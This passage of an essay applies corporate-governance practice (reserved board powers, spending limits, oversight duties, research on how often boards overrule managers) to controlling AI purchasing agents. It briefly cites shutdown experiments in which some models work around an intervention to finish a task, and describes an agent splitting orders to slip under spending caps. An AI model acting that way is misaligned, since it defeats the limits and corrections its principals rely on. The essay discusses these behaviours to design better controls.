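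The Delaware Supreme Court did not decide whether the founder's vetoes had been valid under section 141(a). Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes that the court also avoided ruling on the substance of the new section 122(18). The Court of Chancery's 2024 reasoning is therefore no longer binding, but no higher court has rejected it. The question has lost most of its practical importance for new contracts, because section 122(18) now permits such vetoes.

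### Schedules, money limits and vetoes

To find out whether a manager may sign a contract, directors usually consult documents the company has written for the purpose rather than section 141(a) or article 5. One is a schedule of matters reserved for the board. Britain's Cadbury Committee, which wrote an influential code of corporate governance in 1992, recommended that every listed company have such a schedule to keep control of the company firmly with its directors. A typical schedule includes the strategy and annual budget, the published accounts, dividends, large acquisitions, and the appointment and dismissal of the chief executive. Changes to the schedule are also reserved, because a manager who could amend it could remove any item.

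A delegation-of-authority table shows how large a commitment each person below the board may make on the company's behalf. The manufacturer from the earlier examples might use the following invented table for its human staff.

| Decision | Buyer | Purchasing manager | Chief executive | Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order within the budget | Up to 5,000 euros | Up to 50,000 | Up to 500,000 | Above 500,000 |
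| Order outside the budget | Never | Up to 5,000 | Up to 50,000 | Above 50,000 |
| Supply contract | Up to 3 months | Up to 1 year | Up to 3 years | Over 3 years |
| New loan or bank account | Never | Never | Never | Always |

Suppose 1,900 of the firm's 2,000 monthly orders are for 5,000 euros or less, another 96 are for up to 50,000, and four are larger. The buyers decide 95% of orders themselves. The purchasing manager approves four or five a day, and the chief executive about one a week. The board might see one or two a year.

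Such a table needs rules against evasion. A buyer who wants 58,800 euros' worth of steel could place 12 orders of 4,900 euros each without anyone's approval, although the total exceeds even his manager's limit. Companies therefore add linked orders together and count a contract at its full value, so a three-year supply contract at 2,000 euros a month counts as 72,000 euros. Limits also need updating. If prices rise by 3% a year, a fixed limit of 50,000 euros loses about a quarter of its real value in ten years, and more and more routine orders need the chief executive's approval.

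The amount of money involved is only a rough measure of a decision's importance. Changing a supplier's bank details costs nothing in itself, and skipping a safety inspection saves money, but either can ruin a firm. The table therefore has rows for kinds of decision as well as columns for amounts, and some decisions go to the board whatever the amount.

A company may also be bound by a contract that exceeds its internal limits. If a purchasing manager signs an 80,000-euro contract above his limit and the supplier reasonably believes he has the authority, English law will usually hold the company to it, though the company can discipline the manager. A limit enforced by the payment system is safer than one that exists only in a document, as Knight Capital's unenforced $2 million limit showed.

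A venture capital fund that buys a fifth of a young company can't outvote the founders, so it typically asks for a veto over certain actions, such as issuing new shares, selling the company or taking on large debts. These vetoes protect the fund from decisions that could destroy the value of its stake, while leaving ordinary management to the founders.

The articles of the London drapery business in *Quin & Axtens Ltd v Salmon* (1909) let either of two men, Axtens and Salmon, block certain board decisions. Salmon objected when the board wanted to buy one property and rent out another. A majority of shareholders then voted for the same transactions, but the House of Lords held that their vote couldn't override his veto. The veto, like the directors' power in the 1906 case, was part of the bargain in the articles.

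A veto can also stop a company from acting at all, because its holder needs no reason and may be protecting interests that other shareholders don't share. Salmon could block good purchases as well as bad ones. As the list of vetoes grows, its holder comes closer to running the company by refusing what others propose, which was the pension fund's complaint about Moelis.

### The duty to stay informed

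Once a board has delegated a decision, its main duty is to know what is going on. Delaware's courts were slow to require this. In 1963, in a case about price-fixing at the manufacturer Allis-Chalmers, the state's Supreme Court held that directors didn't have to set up a system to look for wrongdoing they had no reason to suspect.

*In re Caremark* (1996) changed this. The authorities had prosecuted Caremark, a health-care company, over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. It pleaded guilty to a fraud charge and paid about $250 million in penalties and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to prevent this. Chancellor William Allen had to decide only whether to approve a settlement, but he also restated the law. Directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system that gives them timely and accurate information, including about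 whether the company is obeying the law.

Under Allen's standard, directors would be personally liable only for a sustained or systematic failure of oversight, such as making no attempt to set up a reporting system. They wouldn't be liable just because their system missed something. Allen called a claim for failed oversight possibly the hardest in company law for a shareholder to win, and Caremark's directors paid nothing under the settlement.

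In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that a board violates its duty if it makes no effort to set up a reporting system, or if it has one and deliberately fails to monitor it. The court treated either failure as disloyalty rather than carelessness. Delaware companies may exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

For years, courts dismissed most of these claims, but *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was an exception. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream, had an outbreak of listeria in its factories. Three people died, and in 2015 the company recalled all its products. A shareholder used his right to inspect company records to obtain the board's minutes. According to his complaint, the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular time to discuss it, and management had no procedure for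 reporting on it to the directors. Managers had received several reports of contamination in the years before the outbreak, but nothing in the minutes showed that the board had heard of them.

Blue Bell's directors replied that the company followed food regulations, that inspectors visited its factories, and that managers regularly told the board about operations. The lower court accepted this and dismissed the case. The Supreme Court reversed, because none of these facts meant that the board itself had tried to monitor food safety, the most important legal risk for a company that sells only food. General reports about the business didn't count as a system for monitoring that risk.

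Under *Marchand*, a board has to make someone responsible for the company's central risks, set a regular time to discuss them, and have a rule for which bad news must reach the directors. The case doesn't establish what Blue Bell's board knew. The directors had asked for a dismissal before trial, so the court had to assume that the shareholder's account was true, and the case later settled.

The duty also covers responding to warnings. In 2021, the Court of Chancery let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors over the two crashes of the 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that the board had no regular process for monitoring aircraft safety before the first crash, and then treated that crash mainly as a publicity problem instead of investigating whether the aircraft was safe.

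These decisions leave matters such as ice-cream recipes and aircraft parts to managers, but the board must find out when something is going badly wrong. Directors are liable only for extreme failures of oversight, so a board that has avoided liability hasn't necessarily overseen the company well.

### How often boards overrule managers

Boards meet in private, so outsiders rarely learn how often directors reject a manager's proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, obtained the full minutes of 11 Israeli companies in which the state held shares. The minutes covered one year at each company between 2007 and 2009 and recorded what every participant said. The researchers' 2011 working paper gives the details. It covers 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, with 1,422 decisions and 1,037 items on which the directors only received an update. (The text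 sometimes swaps these two totals, but the breakdown by subject supports this version.)

The boards departed from the chief executive's proposal in 2.5% of their decisions, which is about 36 decisions in all, or roughly three a year at each company. They rejected 0.9% outright and accepted another 1.5% only in part (the figures are rounded). Directors also usually agreed with one another, and 97.5% of the votes were unanimous.

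| Subject | Decisions | Not fully in line with the chief executive |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and benefits | 308 | 4.5% |
| Finance | 221 | 4.5% |
| Audit and contracts | 354 | 2.0% |
| Business matters | 192 | 1.0% |
| Formalities | 347 | 0.6% |

Nearly a quarter of the decisions were formalities, such as approving the minutes of the previous meeting. Excluding these, the boards still departed from the proposal in only about 3% of cases. In 99% of all decisions, management presented a single option, which the board could accept or refuse.

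Besides voting, directors asked for further information on 11% of all items, and on 9% they took what the researchers call an initiative, such as changing the details of a lease or writing a new policy. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against part of a proposal. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach conclude that boards are "active monitors", which mostly supervise but occasionally manage.

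The boards were most active in deciding who should run the company. They took an initiative on 25 of the 68 items (37%) about appointing or dismissing executives, about four times the average. Four of the 11 companies replaced their chief executive that year or were in the process of replacing them. The board had forced out at least two of those chief executives, though their departures could have looked voluntary from outside. Counting votes against proposals therefore misses the most drastic way a board overrules a manager, which is to remove them.

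The sample is small and unusual. The state wholly owned nine of the companies and about half of the other two. Ministers appointed the directors, whose reappointment didn't depend on company performance, and most directors earned between $185 and $350 per meeting. The researchers expect that directors with more money at stake would be more active, but they note that interviews with directors of large American companies had already suggested that boards avoid confronting the chief executive. The minutes also don't cover conversations outside the boardroom, where a chief executive may learn that a proposal has no chance and drop it.

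### Whether rare dissent is a good sign

A board that rejects 2.5% of proposals may have a good chief executive and be stopping every bad proposal, or it may be receiving bad proposals 10% of the time and approving three out of every four. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what happened before the vote and how the approved proposals turned out.

The minutes contain some evidence of healthy delegation. Directors often disagreed in discussion before the minority voted with the majority. At one company, the board thought the chief executive's budget was far too high and told him to write another with large cuts. A chief executive who has been through this once will probably bring a leaner budget the next year, and the board will approve it without dispute. The minutes would then show less dissent because the earlier refusal had worked.

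At another company, the board also wanted large cuts. The chief executive replied that he regarded interference in his budget as close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved it unchanged. The minutes make the approval look unanimous, although the directors had just said they thought the budget was wrong. When directors can override a chief executive only by risking his departure, they will accept a lot they disagree with before doing so.

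The subjects boards intervened on can support either view. Directors objected most often to staff benefits and financial matters, and hardly ever to business decisions. This makes sense if managers know the business better than directors do, but are less impartial about their own pay and perks. But boards may also spend time on what they find easy to understand. One board spent two meetings discussing which employees should get a company car and what type it should be. At another company, the chief executive chose a new strategic partner, one of the most important decisions of the year, and merely informed the board. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

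Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach also estimate that each additional director at a meeting made disagreement with the chief executive about 20% more likely. Attendance shouldn't matter so much if boards rejected proposals purely on their merits. A larger group may be more likely to include someone willing to object, though controversial proposals may also attract more directors.

The voting figures can't capture the most worrying case, in which the board doesn't hear about problems. One young chief executive was good at starting projects but poor at daily operations. The operating figures he regularly gave the board became so bad that he stopped reporting them. The directors took many months to agree that he wasn't the right person for the job. During that time they could approve everything he proposed, because they no longer received the figures that might have made them object. Similarly, if the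 complaint against Blue Bell was accurate, its directors never overruled a manager about listeria because nobody had told them there was any.

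## Reserved powers applied to AI agents

The Israeli boards departed from the chief executive's proposal in only 2.5% of their decisions. A principal who treated an AI agent as a company treats its managers would overrule it about as rarely. Whether she should depends on whether companies' reasons for leaving managers alone also apply to AI agents. A manager often knows more about the business than the board does, and supervising him takes time and money. Economists also argue that he may work less hard if he expects the board to overrule him. Some of these reasons depend on human motivation, so they may not hold for an AI agent.

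### Overruling and a manager's effort

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board can reverse anything a manager proposes, but if it knows little about the matter, it does better to approve the proposal than to pick an alternative blindly. In that case, the manager has real authority.

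In their model, a principal and a manager choose among several projects, some of which would do serious damage. Each can spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. If the principal finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the manager finds out, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it. If neither does, nothing happens. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, the principal's expected profit is:

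q·B + (1 − q)·m·a·B

Here B is the profit from her favourite project, q is the probability that she learns what the projects are worth, and m is the probability that the manager does. The manager's favourite project earns her a fraction a of B on average.

The manager's research changes the outcome only if the principal is uninformed, which has probability 1 − q. Investigating more gives her more control, but it makes his research worth less to him, so he does less of it.

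In an invented example, B is 100,000 euros and a is 0.9. If the principal never investigates, the manager learns what the projects are worth 80% of the time, and her expected profit is 72,000 euros. If she investigates enough to learn their worth herself one time in five, and the manager's effort falls in proportion to his chance of deciding, he learns it only 64% of the time. Her expected profit then drops to 66,080 euros, before subtracting the cost of her own time. With an agent that can't be discouraged, whose probability would stay at 80%, the same amount of checking would raise her expected profit to 77,600 euros.

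A company can protect a manager's initiative by giving him the right to decide or by making it hard for his boss to intervene. Aghion and Tirole show that a boss with many subordinates has less time to investigate each one, which encourages the subordinates to do their own research. They conclude that the best organisations are, in a sense, always overloaded. Overloading an AI agent's supervisor has no such benefit and leads the supervisor to approve more bad orders.

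The model shows how overruling can backfire, but it doesn't measure how much real managers reduce their effort. It also assumes that the manager doesn't respond to pay, although Aghion and Tirole say they can relax this assumption.

### Delegation as a promise

*Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) assumes that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision. A contract therefore can't give him the right to decide, as Aghion and Tirole assume it can. She can only lend him the right by promising not to interfere. No court will enforce the promise, so she keeps it only as long as her future dealings with him are worth more to her than what she would gain by breaking it.

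She is tempted when the subordinate picks a project that harms her. If she blocks it, he will expect her to make all such decisions from then on, and she loses the benefits of delegating. An online summary of the model, *Baker Gibbons Murphy (1999)* (2010), gives the condition for keeping the promise, which amounts to:

loss from the bad project < yearly gain from delegating ÷ yearly discount rate

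Suppose delegating brings the boss 10,000 euros more a year than deciding everything herself, and she discounts the future at 10% a year. Delegation is then worth 100,000 euros to her. She will accept a project that costs her 50,000 euros, but not one that costs 150,000.

A buyer can cancel an AI agent's order one day and let the agent act freely the next without having to win back its trust. However, she may still need to protect her reputation with other people. Suppliers who see many orders cancelled may raise their prices, and an employee who maintains the agent's mandate may stop improving it if his manager keeps overruling the results.

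### Which reasons hold for an AI agent

| Reason to leave a manager alone | Does it hold for an AI agent? |
|---|---|
| He knows more about the matter | Yes, unless the principal has information that the agent lacks |
| Supervising him costs time, money and attention | Yes, especially if the agent takes thousands of actions |
| He will do less research if he expects to be overruled | Mostly no |
| He may refuse the job or resign | No |
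| The boss will lose her reputation for not interfering | Only with suppliers and staff |

An override can still change how an AI agent behaves later. A purchasing agent that keeps a record of cancellations might conclude that the buyer dislikes a supplier, when she only wanted a smaller quantity. She can reduce this risk by recording her reason. The shutdown experiments that Perez cites also suggest that some models work around an intervention to finish a task. Neither effect is a loss of morale, and the buyer can address both with clearer instructions and controls that the agent can't change.

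A principal with useful information can therefore overrule an AI agent more freely than a board can overrule a manager. The remaining reasons for restraint apply to reviewing everything and overruling on a hunch, but not to cancelling an order when she knows that the supplier is about to close.

### Where the comparison with managers breaks down

So far, the comparison favours using the power to overrule more freely. Other differences favour giving the agent less power in the first place.

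In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) uses economic theory and agency law, the law on people who act for others, to compare AI agents with human ones. He finds the same basic problems in both. The agent knows things the principal doesn't, has to use discretion, may not serve her interests, and may pass work on to others. But he argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on AI agents.

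A share of the profits won't motivate a system that doesn't want money. Developers could try to build in self-interest, but Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's point that a program that cared about its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else. Incentives may also address the wrong problem. Managers often do harm by putting their own interests first, but with AI agents the cause is often that they can't cope with an unfamiliar task.

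Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment that shows such a failure of competence. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending-machine business in its office. Claude found products that employees wanted, but it sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to people who asked, and lost money that month. Anthropic later tried improved models, with a second AI agent as "CEO", and the business did much better in the company's own offices. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, the same system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. A bonus wouldn't have helped Claude, and adding an AI boss didn't reliably solve the problem, though these were 2025 models and newer ones may be harder to exploit.

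Enforcement is also weaker. Nobody can fine, imprison or shame an AI agent in a way that deters it. The principal can dismiss it, but this may hurt her business if it depends on the agent, and the threat of dismissal doesn't make the agent more careful. Kolt notes the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's objection that companies raise a similar problem. A company can't go to prison either, yet the law can influence it through the people who own and run it. Liability could similarly make an AI agent's developer or user more careful. That is a good reason to hold them liable, but liability works by changing how people build and supervise agents, so it doesn't replace limits on what the agent can do.

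Because a human agent has a legal duty of loyalty, the principal also doesn't have to write down every prohibition. A purchasing manager knows that he mustn't favour his brother's firm, even if his contract doesn't mention it. An AI agent has no such legal duty and, as Baum and colleagues point out, no professional upbringing, so its mandate has to be more explicit. For example, agency law normally lets an agent appoint a subagent only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. An AI purchasing agent might start other AI agents to compare quotations, so the principal should specify in its mandate whether it may do so and whether those agents may place orders.

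Copies of an AI agent are more likely than a team of people to all make the same mistake at once. Suppose a firm has ten factories, each with a human buyer who has a 5% chance of paying a certain forged invoice for 5,000 euros. If a fraudster sends it to all ten buyers and they decide independently, they will almost certainly not all pay. If ten identical AI agents with the same 5% chance handle the invoices instead, and always react alike, the firm has a 5% chance of losing 50,000 euros. The average loss is 2,500 euros either way, but losing the full 50,000 is far more likely with the copies. Real copies won't always react alike, because they see different records and their output varies. Copies can also be easier to correct, since a single correction can fix the fault in all ten.

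Ten copies of a fast agent may do ten times as much harm as one in the time it takes to stop them. A firm should therefore set limits for all copies together as well as for each one.

Authors disagree about how far to take the comparison with human organisations. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, accepts most of it. He treats delegation as an organisational relationship in which the principal keeps the power to suspend, change or revoke the agent's authority. He proposes five conditions for legitimate delegation:

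- The user has authorised it and can withdraw the authorisation.
- It has clear limits, such as spending thresholds or kinds of decision.
- The user can find out what the agent did, and why.
- The user can interrupt, revise or refuse the agent's actions.
- The user stays able to supervise and judge the work.

A company could apply the first four conditions to a manager almost unchanged. The fifth goes beyond what most delegation to managers requires, since a board doesn't usually worry about losing the knowledge to run a factory. Mateescu supports his conditions with arguments from earlier research but doesn't test whether agents that meet them are safer.

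Lawyers are also divided. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, reports that several authors use agency law to analyse AI agents but think it needs changes. One wants to amend the law to recognise computer programs as agents. The review objects that this debate relies on the common law, which developed in England and is also used in the United States, and leaves out civil law and other legal systems.

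A firm can borrow a schedule of reserved decisions for an AI agent without first settling the agent's legal status, because the schedule keeps those decisions away from the agent whatever its status or motives. Methods that rely on a manager's ambition, conscience or fear of dismissal don't carry over to AI agents.

### Fixing the mandate and inspecting the results

Baum and colleagues call the mandate a "normative agenda". The principal writes it down before the agent starts, including the triggers that require human involvement. Afterwards, she compares what the agent did with the mandate and revises the mandate where necessary.

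The mandate can't be a complete list of rules, because a single fact can reverse the right decision, and no list can include every such fact in advance. For example, the research group leader's secretary agent may normally decline unsolicited requests from journalists, but if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator, that may be a reason to accept.

Inspection therefore has to do more than find broken rules. It can show the principal a commitment she never wrote down, as when a week of refused meetings reminds her how much supervising students matters to her. It can reveal cases where the mandate didn't specify which of two aims should take priority. It also gives people affected by the agent a chance to object. A small supplier, for example, might object that it lost its orders because the purchasing agent always took the lowest quote.

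Baum and colleagues distinguish four ways in which this arrangement can fail. The purchasing examples are invented.

| Failure | Example | Whose failure |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The mandate doesn't mention dependence on one supplier | The principal's |
| Translation | The mandate mentions it, but the system can't turn it into something the agent can follow | The provider's |
| Compliance | The system contains the rule, but the agent breaks it | The provider's |
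| Inspection | Nobody checks each supplier's share of the orders, or the log doesn't show it | The principal's, or the provider's if the log is inadequate |

The distinction is useful because each failure needs a different remedy. Rewriting the mandate helps if a rule was missing, but not if the agent ignores rules that are already there. Baum and colleagues also conclude that the principal should postpone using a high-risk agent if it can't follow such a mandate or if she can't inspect and revise the mandate.

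### Who answers when nobody is at fault

Suppose the firm has written a sensible mandate and inspected the agent's work regularly, and a fraudster still succeeds with a trick nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal must answer for the loss anyway. They call this strict moral answerability, where "strict" means that it doesn't depend on fault, as with some offences in law.

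Answering in this sense means explaining and justifying what one did, which is different from accepting blame. The principal might show that the mandate was adequate, or admit a gap but explain why she couldn't reasonably have known about it. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. People whose interests the mandate should have protected are entitled to ask her for this explanation, even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did.

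The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that a person is answerable only if she had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what happened. Nobody can respond to a danger she couldn't foresee. Baum and colleagues adopt a reply by their co-author Maximilian Kiener. The principal had no opportunity to stop this particular fraud, but she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against fraud in general, for example by limiting payments.

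This reply is convincing for someone who controlled the mandate. It doesn't work for a junior buyer who supervises an agent under limits she couldn't change, because she never had the earlier opportunity. In a firm, the person who answers for the agent should therefore be someone with the power to change its mandate or stop using it. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single human principal and say it needs further work before it covers an institution, so they don't settle how a firm should divide this duty among its staff.

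The developer may have to answer too. Baum and colleagues argue that the developer and the principal can both owe a full explanation, because responsibility is not a fixed amount to divide between them. Who has to pay compensation is a separate question, which the paper leaves open.

### The objection that such control is an illusion

Written rules and inspection records can make a firm look in control when it isn't. A manager might sign an inspection report each month without reading the log, much as Knight Capital's chief executive certified controls that had serious gaps.

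Baum and colleagues accept that their approach is open to this objection, but reply that it makes an illusion easier to detect, because someone can compare the agent's actions with the reasons in the mandate. They don't claim that the approach prevents the illusion, and they present no evidence from a firm that has tried the approach.

Under their definition of control, an agent tracks a reason only if it would have acted differently had the reason been different. The firm could test this by adding a rule that no supplier may receive more than 40% of the spending on bolts, then running the agent on last month's data. If the agent places the same orders as before, with one supplier receiving 70%, the rule has no effect. The firm can also test the human by removing a page from the inspection report and seeing whether anyone asks for it.

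These tests cover only the rules the firm thinks to test. They are still better evidence of control than a signature, and they show that the objection doesn't apply equally to every firm that writes a mandate.

### A schedule for the purchasing agent

The manufacturer could divide its 2,000 monthly orders into three classes. All the figures in this schedule are invented.

| Class | Orders a month | Which orders | What the buyer does | If she does nothing |
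|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 1,900 | Up to 5,000 euros, from a known supplier | Checks a sample and the monthly totals | The order goes out at once |
| Cancellable | 80 | From 5,000 to 50,000 euros, from a known supplier | Reads a list each morning | The order goes out after a day |
| Reserved | 20 | Over 50,000 euros, from a new supplier, or a contract longer than three months | Makes the decision | The firm doesn't order |

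Of the 20 reserved orders, four exceed 50,000 euros, ten are from new suppliers and six are long contracts. (For simplicity, every order from a new supplier and every long contract is worth more than 5,000 euros.)

Each working day, the buyer has about four cancellable orders to check and one reserved decision to make. At one minute per cancellable order and half an hour per reserved decision, this takes a little over 11 hours a month. Spending one minute on every order would take 33 hours, and she would spend no longer on a three-year contract than on a box of screws.

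The software should hold each cancellable order for a day before sending it, so that her right to cancel doesn't depend on the supplier. The firm can immediately send orders for parts that can't wait, as long as the supplier has agreed to accept cancellations.

When the buyer reserves a decision, the agent can still collect quotes and check delivery times. It should give her at least two serious options, because with a single proposal she can do little but accept or refuse. She might also reserve the monthly purchasing plan, since the 39% rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people read them.

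The reserved class should also include decisions that aren't orders, such as accepting a supplier's new bank details, giving another agent the power to buy, and changing the schedule itself. The ordering and payment systems should enforce all the limits.

The firm also keeps a reserve power over the other 1,980 orders. If the buyer hears that a supplier is in trouble, she can cancel any order that hasn't gone out and stop new ones, whatever their size.

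### Splitting orders and cumulative caps

Like a human buyer, the agent could get around the spending limit by splitting a 48,000-euro steel purchase into ten orders of 4,800 euros. It might do this without intending to evade the limit, either because it orders steel whenever stock runs low or because it has found that small orders arrive sooner, since nobody holds them for a day.

A cumulative cap solves this by adding the orders together. Suppose the steel supplier normally gets about 10,000 euros a month in small orders, and the firm caps them at 15,000 euros in any 30 days. The first three orders come to 14,400 euros and go out. The fourth would bring the total to 19,200 euros, so it goes on the morning list, as do the rest. Any order that would bring the total above 50,000 euros becomes a reserved decision.

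The cap needs to cover any 30 days in a row. If it reset each calendar month, the agent could order 14,400 euros' worth on 31 March and the same again on 1 April. Even with a 30-day rolling cap, the agent could place a 4,800-euro order every ten days, which adds up to about 175,000 euros a year. The firm therefore also needs a yearly cap or a yearly review of each supplier.

The agent could also split its steel purchases among ten known suppliers and stay below each supplier's cap. A second cap, on total steel purchases, would catch this. If the firm runs ten copies of the agent, its ordering system has to count their orders together, or each copy could use the full allowance.

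Every cap will sometimes stop a legitimate order, for instance when a large customer doubles its order and the factory needs more steel. That is acceptable here because the delayed order only moves to the morning list. If legitimate orders exceed a cap every month, the firm should raise the cap before the buyer gets used to ignoring it.

### When a decision should change class

A decision's class depends on the expected harm from a mistake and the chance of undoing it. If a supplier stops accepting returns, larger orders from it should move from the cancellable class to the reserved one. Orders from a new supplier can move from reserved to cancellable once the firm has checked the supplier's bank details and received a few good deliveries. A wave of forged invoices is a reason to hold even small payments for a while.

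The agent's record also matters. International experts who met in Singapore in May 2026 recommended relaxing approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable. Similarly, a company might raise a manager's spending limit after a good year.

The firm needs a longer record when mistakes cost more. With the invented figures from the cost rule, reviewing orders where a mistake costs 50 euros breaks even if 7.8% of them are harmful. After 38 correct orders in a row, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is lower. If a mistake costs 5,000 euros, the break-even rate is one in 1,250, and the firm needs about 3,750 correct orders in a row for the same confidence. At 80 orders a month, that takes almost four years.

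An AI agent's record also goes out of date more easily than a manager's. The provider may replace the underlying model several times in four years, and a new model may make different mistakes. The firm could test each new version on old orders and temporarily restore the stricter limits. Even if the model stays the same, a long record of handling genuine invoices doesn't show how the agent would handle a forged one.

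The record must also be based on what happened after the orders, such as deliveries, complaints and audits, because a reviewer who catches only a fifth of harmful orders may approve 38 orders in a row even though several were harmful.

Reliability can therefore justify relaxing approval fairly soon where mistakes do little harm and the firm finds out about them. It is a weak reason to drop approval for large payments or long contracts, because the firm will rarely have enough evidence. A single serious mistake is enough to move a kind of order to a stricter class until someone has found the cause. The firm can do this at once because it doesn't have to worry about discouraging the agent.
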